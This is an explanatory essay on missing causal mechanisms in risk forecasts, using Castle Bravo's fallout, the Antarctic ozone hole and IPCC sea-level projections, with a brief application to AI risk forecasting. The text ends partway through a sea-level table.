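# Forecasting AI risk when a causal mechanism may be missing from the model

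## What is a missing mechanism, and how does it differ from an uncertain number?

Forecasters who estimate the chance of a disaster usually work from a model, a simplified account of the processes that could cause the disaster, with numbers attached. The forecast can fail because some of the numbers are wrong, or because the model leaves out a process that matters, in which case better numbers don't help. A *missing mechanism* is a causal process that strongly affects the outcome but is not in the forecasting model. The best-known example is probably the chemistry that opens a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring, which was absent from the models of ozone loss when scientists reported the hole in 1985. Forecasts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) seem exposed to the same failure because they mostly describe harms that have not happened yet.

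### Two forecasts for one bomb

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), making it the largest American nuclear test. The device's designers had expected much less, but sources disagree about how much. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, so the real yield was 2.1 to 2.5 times the forecast. Six weeks after the test, its commander and its scientific director wrote in Joint Task Force Seven's *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954) that the most probable yield had been predicted as 3 to 5 megatons, with an upper limit of about 8.

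The fuel in Castle Bravo contained two isotopes (variants) of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that modern computer codes at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, show lithium-7 adding little to the yield. A colleague at the rival Livermore laboratory ran the same problem and got similar results. Popular histories, and *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014), wrongly say that the designers assumed only lithium-6 would react, and that the yield more than doubled because lithium-7 reacted too. If that were true, Bravo's yield would be an ideal example of a missing mechanism. Bates and Chadwick can only guess at the real cause, but they suggest the equations of state, which relate a material's pressure to its density and temperature. If they are right, the designers' model included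 the process but described it badly.

Bravo did have a missing mechanism in a different forecast, the one predicting where the radioactive debris would come down. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), planners at Joint Task Force Seven, the military and civilian body that ran the test, treated the source of the fallout as a column about 15 miles across, reaching from the ground to the base of the stratosphere. They then worked out where the winds would carry the particles that fell from it. They expected much of the debris to rise into the stratosphere, but left that part out of the forecast because they thought it would stay aloft until it had scattered and lost most of its radioactivity. They had some evidence for this, since observers could account for just 5% of the debris from the only earlier megaton-scale test, Ivy Mike in 1952.

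Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across in the stratosphere. It carried pulverized coral from the reef, some in grains heavy enough to fall fast, and dangerous fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders were overexposed.

The planners allowed for error in their numbers. They doubled the period in which they expected significant fallout, from 6 hours to 12. They doubled the size of the danger zone to allow for smaller particles than earlier studies had indicated, since small particles drift farther. They also widened the zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10. But all these margins applied to fallout from the column, and the fallout on the atolls came from the head of the cloud. A comparison in Kunkle and Ristvet's history shows the effect of leaving out the head. Using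 the same method of calculation and the actual winds, it puts dangerous fallout only northwest of the inhabited atolls when the column is the sole source, but extends it over the atolls when the head is included.

The surprise in the yield doesn't explain the accident either. A 7-megaton test later in the same series made a cloud that spread to 45 miles across in ten minutes, and Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at the yield its designers expected. (The 1954 memorandum gives the extra yield more of the blame.)

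### What a forecasting model contains

A forecasting model is a set of rules for getting from things the forecaster can measure or guess to the thing the forecaster wants to know. Its *structure* is the choice of processes and the links between them. Its *parameters* are the numbers that go into those processes. The core of the Bravo fallout model is small enough to write down. A particle that starts at height h and falls at rate r stays in the air for h/r hours, and in that time a wind of speed v carries it a distance

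d = v × h / r

The task force assumed that particles fall 5,000 feet an hour. A particle would then take two hours to fall through 10,000 feet of air, and a 10-knot wind would carry it about 20 nautical miles in that time. This calculation implied that the low-level winds toward Rongelap on the day of the test were harmless, and Kunkle and Ristvet think that was correct. Here v, h and r are parameters, and doubt about their values is *parameter uncertainty*. The assumption that the dangerous particles all start in the column is part of the model's structure, and doubt about which processes and links a model should contain is *structural uncertainty*.

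Forecasters usually express doubt about a quantity as an *uncertainty interval*, a range that they say contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. For example, in July 1954 Los Alamos estimated how readily lithium-7 produces tritium (heavy hydrogen, a fusion fuel) when fast neutrons hit it. The estimate was 325 millibarns (a unit for the likelihood of a nuclear reaction), give or take 75. Bates and Chadwick note that the modern value is 302, well within that range.

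One success is weak evidence about a forecaster, though. The usual test is *coverage*, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. Someone who gives a hundred 90% intervals, only sixty of which contain the true value, has a coverage of 60% and is badly overconfident. The upper limits reported for the Bravo yield can't be scored this way because they have no stated probabilities. The 1954 memorandum puts the result at twice the "probable upper limit". Kunkle and Ristvet cite a radiotelegram from before the test and conclude that 15 megatons was within the maximum the designers thought possible. Perhaps the "probable" and "possible" limits were answers to different questions.

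When measurements are scarce, forecasters have to rely on people's estimates. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from specialists. The planning for Bravo included an informal version. William Ogle, who led the scientific task group, pressed the designers for an official statement of the yield. In the meantime, he set the safe distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. A generous range worked for the yield, which everyone involved knew was uncertain. The generous margins on the fallout forecast failed because the planners had applied them to the wrong source.

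Suppose analysts know of two independent routes to an accident at a plant, and estimate the yearly chance of each at 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 2%. The total is about 2%, but could be as low as 1% if both chances are at the bottom of their ranges, or as high as 4% if both are at the top. If there is also a third route the analysts don't know about, with a chance of 5%, the true total is about 7%. Another decade of research on the two known routes would narrow the range around 2%, so the analysts would become more confident in an estimate that was still about five percentage points too low.

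### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem, and their terms are useful well outside reactors. They rely on probabilistic risk assessments, which model how equipment failures, operator errors and outside events could combine to damage a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides the gaps in knowledge behind such an assessment into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

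Parameter uncertainty concerns inputs such as the failure rate of a pump. Analysts give each input a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation. Model uncertainty arises when there are several defensible ways to represent something and no agreement on which is best. For example, there are competing models of how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. Analysts typically choose one approach, then try the alternatives to see whether the answer changes enough to matter. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that are missing from the assessment.

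A missing mechanism is a form of completeness uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is a wider term that covers both completeness uncertainty and most of what Drouin and colleagues call model uncertainty. In practice, model uncertainty differs from completeness uncertainty because the rival models, such as those of a pump seal, already exist and an analyst can run each of them.

Almost any missing mechanism can be rewritten, after the fact, as a parameter that the model implicitly set to zero, such as the amount of fallout from the stratosphere. Logically, then, a missing mechanism and a wrong number seem to differ only in how the model is described. Drouin and colleagues grant something close to this when they remark that no precise line separates model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty. But rewriting the mechanism afterward doesn't help a forecaster much, because forecasters don't put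 an uncertainty range on a parameter they haven't included.

### Known omissions and unconceived mechanisms

Drouin and colleagues divide completeness uncertainty further, by whether analysts know about the contributor they have left out. Missing mechanisms in general can be divided the same way. A *known omission* is a mechanism that someone had already proposed when the forecast was made, but that the forecasters left out of the model. An *unconceived mechanism* is one that nobody had proposed by then.

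A risk model may omit a known mechanism for ordinary reasons. There may be no accepted method for modeling it, as is usually the case with the ageing of a plant or the habits of the organization that runs it. The plant's owner may never have commissioned a model of earthquakes. Or the analysts may believe the mechanism's contribution is negligible and have no budget to check, as can happen with fires started by earthquakes.

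The missing mechanism at Bravo was a known omission. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling the Ivy Mike cloud, reported possible fallout from that cloud's stratospheric head. The planners took this seriously enough that they refused to use the trapping theory as a reason to relax their rules about wind direction. They still left the head out of the fallout forecast because they reasoned that particles falling at the usual 5,000 feet an hour would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground and would no longer be dangerous by then. They left out a process because they relied on a wrong number. Known omissions probably often arise this way, so a decision to leave out a process because its effect seems small is only as reliable as the estimate of that effect.

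Whether a mechanism is a known omission or unconceived can change over time. In 1943 nobody knew that fast neutrons could produce tritium from lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick judge that by early 1954 physicists knew enough about the nucleus that they should have expected this, but the first report of anyone observing it appeared only that March. The classification also depends on whose knowledge counts. A mechanism described only in one obscure paper is technically a known omission, but it is effectively unconceived for a team that has never read the paper.

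It is useful to keep the categories apart because they may need different remedies. Forecasters can add a known omission to the model, or they can do what nuclear analysts call a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst plausible version of the omitted process and checks whether the conclusion still holds. A bounding analysis was feasible for Bravo. Less than a week after the test, analysts had calculated the fallout from a cloud head 70 to 100 miles wide and found the populated atolls inside the pattern. Before the test they would have had to guess the width, but even a rough guess would have been enough to reveal the danger.

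An analyst cannot put bounds on a mechanism that no one has thought of. Drouin and colleagues accept that no analysis can address such a mechanism, and turn to protections that work even when no one has identified the threat: defense in depth (several independent layers of protection), safety margins, and monitoring after the decision. The task force took a similar precaution in 1952. It knew almost nothing about fallout from multi-megaton explosions, so it moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship before firing Ivy Mike. Before Bravo, it evacuated none of the inhabited atolls because its forecast showed no significant fallout there.

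### Missing mechanisms that lower the risk

A missing mechanism can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Drouin and colleagues mention risk assessments that leave out a reactor's main feedwater system, which can help to cool the plant after a disturbance. The omission makes an accident look more likely than it is. Fallout forecasts could err in the same direction. Four of the six tests in Bravo's series took place on barges, partly because an explosion over deep water lifts fewer of the large solid particles that fall close by. Anyone who forecast local fallout from a barge test by scaling up a test over a reef would probably have predicted too much. A forecaster who suspects that something is missing therefore can't just raise the estimate. The suspicion justifies less confidence in the number, but it takes further argument to show whether the number is too high or too low.

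### What AI risk forecasts try to estimate

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide AI risk modeling into two linked tasks. Analysts lay out *risk pathways*, the steps that lead from a hazard such as an AI capability to actual harm, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The paper points to a lack of historical data and to the way developers make these systems, by fitting billions of internal values to data, which leaves no blueprint showing engineers how the systems might fail. Nuclear-style assessment requires analysts to specify the failure modes in advance, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this isn't possible for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. Past outcomes are scarcest for the catastrophic harms that matter most in these forecasts,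 so there is little data for checking whether a model includes the pathways that lead to them. Waiting for more data helps only slowly, because ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90% if the yearly chance is 1%, and about 74% if it is 3%. Such a decade would barely favor one forecast over the other, and by then the AI systems in use would hardly be the ones the forecasters had in mind.

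## Why did ozone models fail to predict the Antarctic ozone hole?

The chemists who forecast ozone loss in the early 1980s had far better data than AI forecasters have today. They had laboratory measurements of the reactions in their models, decades of ozone readings from the ground, and a satellite that measured ozone over every sunlit part of the Earth. In 1985 some of them published a frank account of what their models might be missing. By then ozone over Antarctica had been thinning every spring for several years, and no model had predicted it.

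### The chlorine cycle in the models

Ozone (O₃) is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometers up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light also creates ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) into free atoms, each of which can join another O₂ molecule.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upward until, above about 20 kilometers, too little ozone lies overhead to shield them from the ultraviolet light that does. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that the chlorine from CFCs would then destroy ozone. Rowland (1991), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, gives the cycle in two steps:

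Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The ClO then reacts with a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine can react with more ozone. Rowland estimates that the average chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before it sinks back into the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

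Chlorine can destroy ozone only when it is in a reactive form. Much of it is held in *reservoir compounds*, mainly hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not destroy ozone. Chlorine nitrate forms when ClO reacts with nitrogen dioxide, so nitrogen oxides help to limit the amount of reactive chlorine. The second step of the cycle also needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only at high altitudes, where ultraviolet light is intense.

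For these reasons, the models predicted the heaviest losses at an altitude of about 40 kilometers, where there is little ozone. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists expected total ozone overhead to fall by only about 1% per decade. Both worked on NASA's satellite ozone data at the time.

The chemistry in the models was basically sound. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* recounts that observers reported ozone loss in the upper stratosphere in the late 1980s. Rowland found that the measured losses near 40 kilometers roughly matched the calculated ones. The hole formed much lower, through reactions missing from the models.

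### What happens on polar clouds

In winter, a vortex of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica from the rest of the stratosphere. The sun doesn't rise, so the trapped air cools as it radiates heat to space. At about −78°C, nitric acid and water freeze into tiny cloud particles. If the air cools another five or six degrees, water ice condenses on them.

The reservoir compounds react on the surfaces of these particles:

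HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

H₂O + ClONO₂ → HOCl + HNO₃

Such reactions are fast on the particles but practically never happen between gas molecules. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) and hypochlorous acid (HOCl) they produce escape into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud. Other reactions on the particles turn most of the remaining nitrogen oxides into nitric acid too. By the end of winter, the air contains a lot of chlorine in forms that sunlight can easily split, and little of the nitrogen dioxide that would normally turn ClO back into chlorine nitrate.

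When the sun comes back in late August, it breaks up the Cl₂ and HOCl almost at once. The chlorine atoms attack ozone and become ClO, exactly as in the ordinary cycle. But the sun is so low that there are few free oxygen atoms, and the ordinary second step stalls. The ClO molecules pair up with each other instead:

ClO + ClO → ClOOCl

ClOOCl + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Both chlorine atoms can now attack ozone again, and each round turns two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen. A similar cycle involving bromine adds to the loss. The chlorine cycle doesn't need free oxygen atoms, so it can run between about 14 and 24 kilometers, where most of the ozone is. In some layers, nearly all the ozone disappears within four to six weeks.

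Two ClO molecules have to meet to pair, so doubling the ClO makes pairing about four times as fast. This helps explain why the hole appeared when it did. In 1987, ClO inside the vortex reached 1.3 parts per billion. According to Rowland, the atmosphere's chlorine, in all chemical forms, totaled less than that until the early 1970s.

### Ten years of changing predictions

From 1974 onward, modelers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeated one calculation roughly every year. They assumed that industry would go on releasing the two main CFCs at the 1974 rate, and worked out how much ozone would be gone once the atmosphere had stopped changing. They used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air with altitude but no latitude. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, chapter 13 of the 1985 international assessment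 of the ozone layer, give the results:

| Year of calculation | 1975 | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual change in total ozone | −14% | −7% | −19% | −5% | −4% | −7% |

Official estimates moved in much the same way. In 1976 the US National Research Council put the eventual ozone loss at 7.5%. By early 1980 it had raised the figure to 16.5% (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*), while a British government report expressed doubt that anyone understood the problem well enough for such estimates to mean much. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered the estimate to between 5 and 7%. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, the issue then faded from public consciousness.

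Johnston and colleagues trace most of the swings to the hydroxyl radical (OH), a reactive fragment of water. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride and turns nitrogen dioxide into inactive nitric acid. Whenever new measurements implied more hydroxyl around 25 kilometers, the calculated damage from CFCs rose and that from nitrogen oxides fell. The same group's forecast for a hypothetical fleet of high-flying aircraft, which emit nitrogen oxides, went from a 10% ozone loss in 1974 to a 4% gain in 1978, then to a 7% loss in 1981.

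Some of the revisions added reactions that chemists had found were missing from earlier models, so the forecasters knew from experience that they could overlook important chemistry. Johnston and colleagues thought one might reasonably hope that "omission of critical steps is now less likely". The calculations had been fairly steady for four years, which must have made this easier to believe. This stability was weak evidence, because a forecast changes only when somebody revises part of the model, and all of these models still assumed that the important reactions took place between gases. *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008) uses the episode as an example of how scientific learning can mislead policy makers.

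### What the 1985 assessment did about uncertainty

For the 1985 chapter, modelers ran six one-dimensional models and three two-dimensional models, which add latitude, using the same scenarios and reaction rates. With CFC releases held at the 1980 level, the one-dimensional models gave an eventual ozone loss of about 5 to 8%. The two-dimensional models gave a loss of about 9% globally, with 4% in the tropics and 14% near the poles.

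Johnston and colleagues then distinguished experimental error in the measured reaction rates from uncertainty about reactions or substances missing from the model, either for lack of data or "because no one has thought of them yet". These sources of uncertainty nearly match the categories of parameter uncertainty, known omission and unconceived mechanism, yet the forecast was about to fail because the model lacked a mechanism.

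The assessment used the Monte Carlo method to account for errors in the rates. In this method, analysts draw each rate at random from the range consistent with laboratory measurements, run the model, and repeat the process hundreds of times. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the rates affects the prediction. Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass did this 329 times with a model at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, assuming that CFC releases continued at the then-current rate. The average ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, compared with a loss of 5.0% when the same model used the recommended value for every rate. Most runs gave small losses, but a few gave much larger ones.

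Many of these runs didn't match the real atmosphere. A random set of rates could, for example, produce far more ClO than instruments had found. In *Sensitivity of an atmospheric photochemistry model to chlorine perturbations*, Stolarski and Douglass (1986) therefore kept only the 125 of 329 runs that matched measurements of ClO, nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide at 25 kilometers. Among those runs, the average ozone loss fell to 3% and the standard deviation fell to 2.2 percentage points.

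This was good statistical practice, and Johnston and colleagues wanted it to become the standard tool for one-dimensional studies. But Stolarski and Douglass's *Uncertainty Calculations and Their Relationship to the Problem of Early Detection* explains that screening against ClO measurements removed virtually every run with a loss above 10%, because those runs had too much ClO in the lower stratosphere. Many of them also failed to match the nitrogen oxide measurements. A parallel study at Livermore had dropped its two most extreme results, which also had much less reactive nitrogen than measurements indicated.

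In early spring, the Antarctic stratosphere has roughly this composition, with a lot of ClO and very little nitrogen oxide. The rejected runs reached that state for the wrong reasons, since they contained no clouds and used faulty rates. But the screening treated the combination as impossible when it was occurring every year in a place the measurements didn't represent. Johnston and colleagues recognized part of the problem, calling it a serious limitation that nobody could say which latitude and season a one-dimensional model should match.

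The researchers hoped that uncertainty from reaction rates would fall to a factor of two. Uncertainty about air movement contributed another factor of two, which they based on expert judgment rather than statistics. Together these made perhaps "as little as a factor of four". They wrote that readers should not be too surprised if the 7% loss calculated in 1985 became 4% or 12% by 1988. Uncertainties due to unknown factors, such as unrecognized chemical species, "cannot be quantified", they said.

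This last statement was correct, but it did not change the numbers. A reader who wanted to know how much ozone might disappear would have come away with the factor of four. The warning also drew little attention to missing chemistry. Johnston and colleagues expected that, as the models matured, the largest uncertainty would probably be future atmospheric levels of methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide.

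### Was the cloud chemistry a known omission?

In their chapter, Johnston and colleagues identified two groups of reactions that they had left out of the models but that might prove important. One group involved sodium from meteors. The other involved chlorine and nitrogen reservoirs reacting on surfaces in the lower stratosphere, and their first example was HCl with ClONO₂, the reaction that frees chlorine on polar clouds. They knew that this reaction was very slow in the gas phase but quite rapid on the walls of laboratory equipment, and they thought it "quite conceivable" that it also ran at a significant rate on sulfuric acid droplets in the stratosphere. They left it out because laboratories hadn't verified how it worked, and they said that for the same reason they couldn't estimate how much uncertainty the omission caused.

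Someone had also put such reactions into a model, and Rowland writes that in 1984 this produced a potentially very large increase in estimates of future ozone loss. He was writing in hindsight and had worked on these reactions himself, so he may remember the early warnings better than most. Researchers had already described the clouds from satellite observations by 1982. Two of the nine panel members who wrote the chapter, Susan Solomon and Donald Wuebbles, were among those who proposed the cloud explanation the following year.

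However, the chapter names the wrong surface. Sulfuric acid droplets are found throughout the lower stratosphere, and the chapter's discussion of them doesn't point to Antarctica or to spring. Besides the reaction that frees the chlorine, the mechanism also needs a cycle that destroys ozone without free oxygen atoms. Otherwise, the extra ClO would have destroyed much less ozone in the weak spring sunlight. That cycle depends on the pairing of ClO molecules, for which Rowland cites work from 1987. It seems that the key reaction was a known omission, but that nobody had yet conceived of the complete mechanism.

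Forecasters could probably have done more with what they knew. Whether surface reactions mattered depended largely on one number, the share of collisions with a surface that lead to a reaction. According to Rowland, conventional wisdom put this at between one in 100,000 and one in a million, too low to affect the stratosphere. When experimenters measured it on ice, they found between one in ten and one in a hundred, at least a thousand times higher than the accepted value. The Castle Bravo planners had likewise left out a process because of a wrong number.

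The 1984 calculation seems to have been close to a bounding analysis. Printing a figure from it beside the factor of four would have shown readers that the stated range depended on leaving out the surface reactions. The calculation still would not have predicted the hole, because a one-dimensional model does not represent individual regions such as Antarctica. At most, it could have shown that global ozone loss might be much larger than anyone was forecasting.

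### The measurements from Halley

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the late 1950s. During the first decade of measurements, the October average was about 310 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone just over three millimeters thick at ground-level pressure. By 1984 the average was below 200. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the decline in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*.

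The paper arrived too late for Johnston and colleagues to consider it fully in the assessment. They gave it one paragraph, summarizing the losses as 5 to 30%, depending on the season, for 1980–84 compared with 1957–73. In one of their two-dimensional models, total ozone at the pole fell by only 2 to 3%. They said it was premature to do more than note the article "with great interest" and recommend that others look at it closely.

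Farman and colleagues blamed the reliance on one-dimensional models for a latitude of 30° north, whose results people often accepted "by default as global estimates". This was a fair criticism, but the missing dimension wasn't the main problem, because two-dimensional models included the poles and also failed to predict the hole. They did predict greater eventual losses near the poles than in the tropics, because ozone-depleted air from around 40 kilometers sinks over the poles in winter. That mechanism was real but much too weak to account for the hole.

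Farman and colleagues' explanation was incomplete too. They correctly suspected that chlorine was responsible and that the extreme cold made Antarctica uniquely sensitive to it, but they thought the chlorine acted mainly by changing the balance between two nitrogen oxides. Rowland notes that even after scientists knew about the hole, nobody could reproduce it in a model limited to reactions between gases. A forecaster who had guessed that Antarctica was special would still have needed the cloud chemistry to predict the hole's size.

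Comparing the ozone hole with the forecasts is unfair in one respect. The Monte Carlo analysis estimated the global loss after the atmosphere had fully adjusted to steady emissions, which would take many decades, whereas the hole was a local, seasonal loss that already existed. In 1987, 1989 and 1990, the Antarctic losses reduced the world's total ozone by about 3% within a month, which happens to equal the average of the screened runs. A forecaster who compared only those two figures might have concluded that the model was doing well.

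### How expectations affected the reading of the data

The models also influenced how scientists analyzed their measurements. Ozone varies from year to year much more in winter than in summer, so a trend is easier to detect in summer data. Because the gas-phase models implied that losses would be similar in all seasons, analysts gave summer readings the most weight when estimating the yearly trend. This is the most precise method if the loss is the same all year, but it hides a loss that is concentrated in winter.

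Suppose ozone has fallen by 4% in winter and 1% in summer, and winter readings scatter twice as widely. The usual statistical rule then gives the winter figure a quarter of the summer figure's weight, so the estimated loss is 1.6%, although the plain average is 2.5%. Rowland describes a real record from Arosa in Switzerland that begins in 1931. Average ozone there was lower in 1970–88 than in 1931–69 in every month, but especially from November to March. Other northern stations showed a similar pattern. In *Neil Harris*, the historian Brysse (2009) interviewed Harris, the chemist who did much of this analysis as Rowland's doctoral student. Harris thought that earlier researchers would probably have seen the signal if they had looked at the seasons separately, although it was fainter then because the records were shorter.

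A better-known story about the ozone hole is mostly wrong. It says that NASA, whose Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1978, missed the hole because its computers threw away readings that were too low to believe. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text, still tells students that scientists instructed the computer to ignore anything outside the expected range. If the story were true, it would clearly show how relying on a model can lead people to discard evidence against it.

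In a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990), Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, corrected the story that its software had deleted the low readings. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors but kept them. When the team processed the October 1983 data in the summer of 1984, it noticed a sudden jump in flags. It compared the flagged readings with those from the South Pole ground station, as it normally did with odd readings. The station was reporting a normal 300 units, so the satellite appeared to be at fault. The station's operators later acknowledged that they had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

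New data from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite readings. That December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague, five months before the British paper came out. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, blames poor communication more than overconfidence in algorithms. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British authors, had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a center that didn't run the satellite instruments, and nobody had processed that month's satellite data yet. The British data were also missing from the international archive that NASA used for its checks.

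Farman gave a less kind account in an oral-history interview that a reader quoted beneath Gavin's article. He said that NASA had been flagging something like 70% of the October data while no one was looking. The conference summary is evidence against this, since the team could hardly have written it without looking at the data.

The popular story is still partly true. The software calculated total ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and it couldn't reliably process anything far outside that range. But the range came from past observations, not from the models of CFC damage. Those models seem to have had a more indirect influence. Bhartia and McPeters recall that after the instruments began to degrade, an international panel judged them unsuitable for monitoring ozone because the models predicted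 such small changes. An instrument too unsteady to detect a loss of 1% in a decade could still detect a loss of a third, but no one had a reason to look for one. The summer weighting is therefore better evidence than the satellite data that a missing mechanism can distort how people read their data.

### How scientists established the cause

After the Halley paper, scientists took three kinds of explanation seriously. The first was that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone. The second was that atmospheric circulation had changed, so air with little ozone was rising from below. The third was that a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which had sunk into the polar stratosphere and destroyed ozone there. Farman and colleagues had already argued against the second in the Halley paper, because the circulation of the lower stratosphere appeared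 not to have changed.

In 1986, Solomon, Garcia, Rowland and Wuebbles proposed in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that reactions on the polar clouds were freeing the chlorine. Researchers could test this by measuring the air inside the vortex. If the clouds were responsible, it should contain a lot of ClO and very little nitrogen oxide. The solar explanation required extra nitrogen oxide, and changes in the circulation gave no obvious reason to expect much ClO.

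American expeditions worked from McMurdo Station in Antarctica in 1986 and 1987. In 1987 researchers also flew two aircraft into the vortex from Punta Arenas in Chile. One, an ER-2, measured ClO and ozone together at an altitude of about 18 kilometers. On 23 August, soon after the end of the polar night, ClO rose sharply as the plane entered the vortex, but ozone hardly changed. By 21 September ClO was still high, and about 80% of the ozone was gone.

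The order of events matters because if the vortex had filled with air that was low in ozone and happened to be high in ClO, both differences should have been present in August. Another flight, on 16 September, crossed a ragged part of the vortex edge and passed repeatedly between the two kinds of air. Ozone fell where ClO rose and recovered where ClO dropped.

The proposed chemistry also fitted the amount of ozone lost. Rowland calculates that, to account for the fastest losses, each ClO molecule had to destroy about 50 ozone molecules a day for six weeks. The pairing cycle could account for most of this loss, and the bromine cycle for much of the rest. In the same year, laboratory experiments showed that the chlorine reactions were fast on ice.

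A well-tested explanation came a little over two years after the Halley paper. In September 1987, with the flights still under way, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC emissions. The new chemistry took longer to be added to the models. In 1991, according to Rowland, the calculations that ranked possible CFC substitutes by their threat to ozone still included only reactions between gases.

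## How have climate projections handled processes their models left out?

Unlike the ozone modelers, sea-level forecasters knew in 2007 that ice sheets could lose ice in ways their models did not represent. They said so at the top of their main table, but many readers still misunderstood the forecast. In 2016, a model that included a dramatic form of ice loss produced much higher projections, which now look too high.

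### How an ice sheet can speed up

An ice sheet gains ice from snowfall and loses it by melting at the surface and flowing into the sea. Ice spreads under its own weight, and near the coast it becomes thin enough to float. The place where it lifts off the ground is the *grounding line*, and the floating part beyond is an *ice shelf*. Melting a shelf barely raises sea level, because the shelf is already floating. But many shelves press against islands or underwater rocks, which holds back the glaciers behind them. If warm seawater thins such a shelf, or the shelf breaks up, the glacier flows faster. Meltwater that drains through cracks to the bed can also make a glacier slide more easily.

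Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on a bed that is below sea level and gets deeper inland, which makes *marine ice sheet instability* possible. When the grounding line retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows out much faster. In a widely used analysis from 2007, the mathematician Christian Schoof found that, without a shelf to hold the ice back, the flow across the grounding line grows roughly as the thickness to the power 4.75. If the ice there is 10% thicker, about 57% more of it flows out (1.1^4.75 ≈ 1.57). Snowfall can't replace that much, so the ice thins, more of it floats, and the grounding line retreats again. This can go on for centuries, until the bed rises or something else restrains the ice.

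ICCI's *Rapid Grounding Line Retreat in Key Regions of Antarctica* (2026) summarizes satellite radar measurements from 1992 to 2025. Over that period, grounding lines retreated 42 kilometers at Smith Glacier, 33 at Pine Island Glacier and 26 at Thwaites Glacier, all in West Antarctica. The areas with the greatest retreat have deep troughs in the seafloor. This is consistent with the instability, but warm water also reaches the ice through deep troughs, so the retreat doesn't prove that the process has become self-sustaining.

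*Marine ice cliff instability* is a separate hypothesis, in which the ice breaks instead of flowing away. About a tenth of a floating block of ice stands above the water. So if the ice shelf in front disappeared, ice just thick enough to rest on a bed 1,000 meters below sea level would end in a cliff about 120 meters high. The stress in a cliff grows with its height, and above some limit the cliff should collapse. If the ice is thicker inland, each collapse may expose a taller cliff, which collapses in turn. This runaway collapse could be much faster than retreat by flow alone.

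### The range of 18 to 59 centimeters

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC (2007) projected that sea level in the 2090s would be 0.18 to 0.59 meters higher than in 1980–1999. These figures are the lowest and highest ends of the ranges for six emissions scenarios. In the summary for governments, the heading above them read "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The top figure comes from the scenario with the highest emissions, which breaks down as follows:

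| Contribution by the 2090s, highest emissions | 5–95% range (meters) |
|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater as it warms | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Glaciers and ice caps outside the two ice sheets | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Snowfall and surface melting, Greenland | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Snowfall and surface melting, Antarctica | −0.14 to −0.03 |
| Total | 0.26 to 0.59 |
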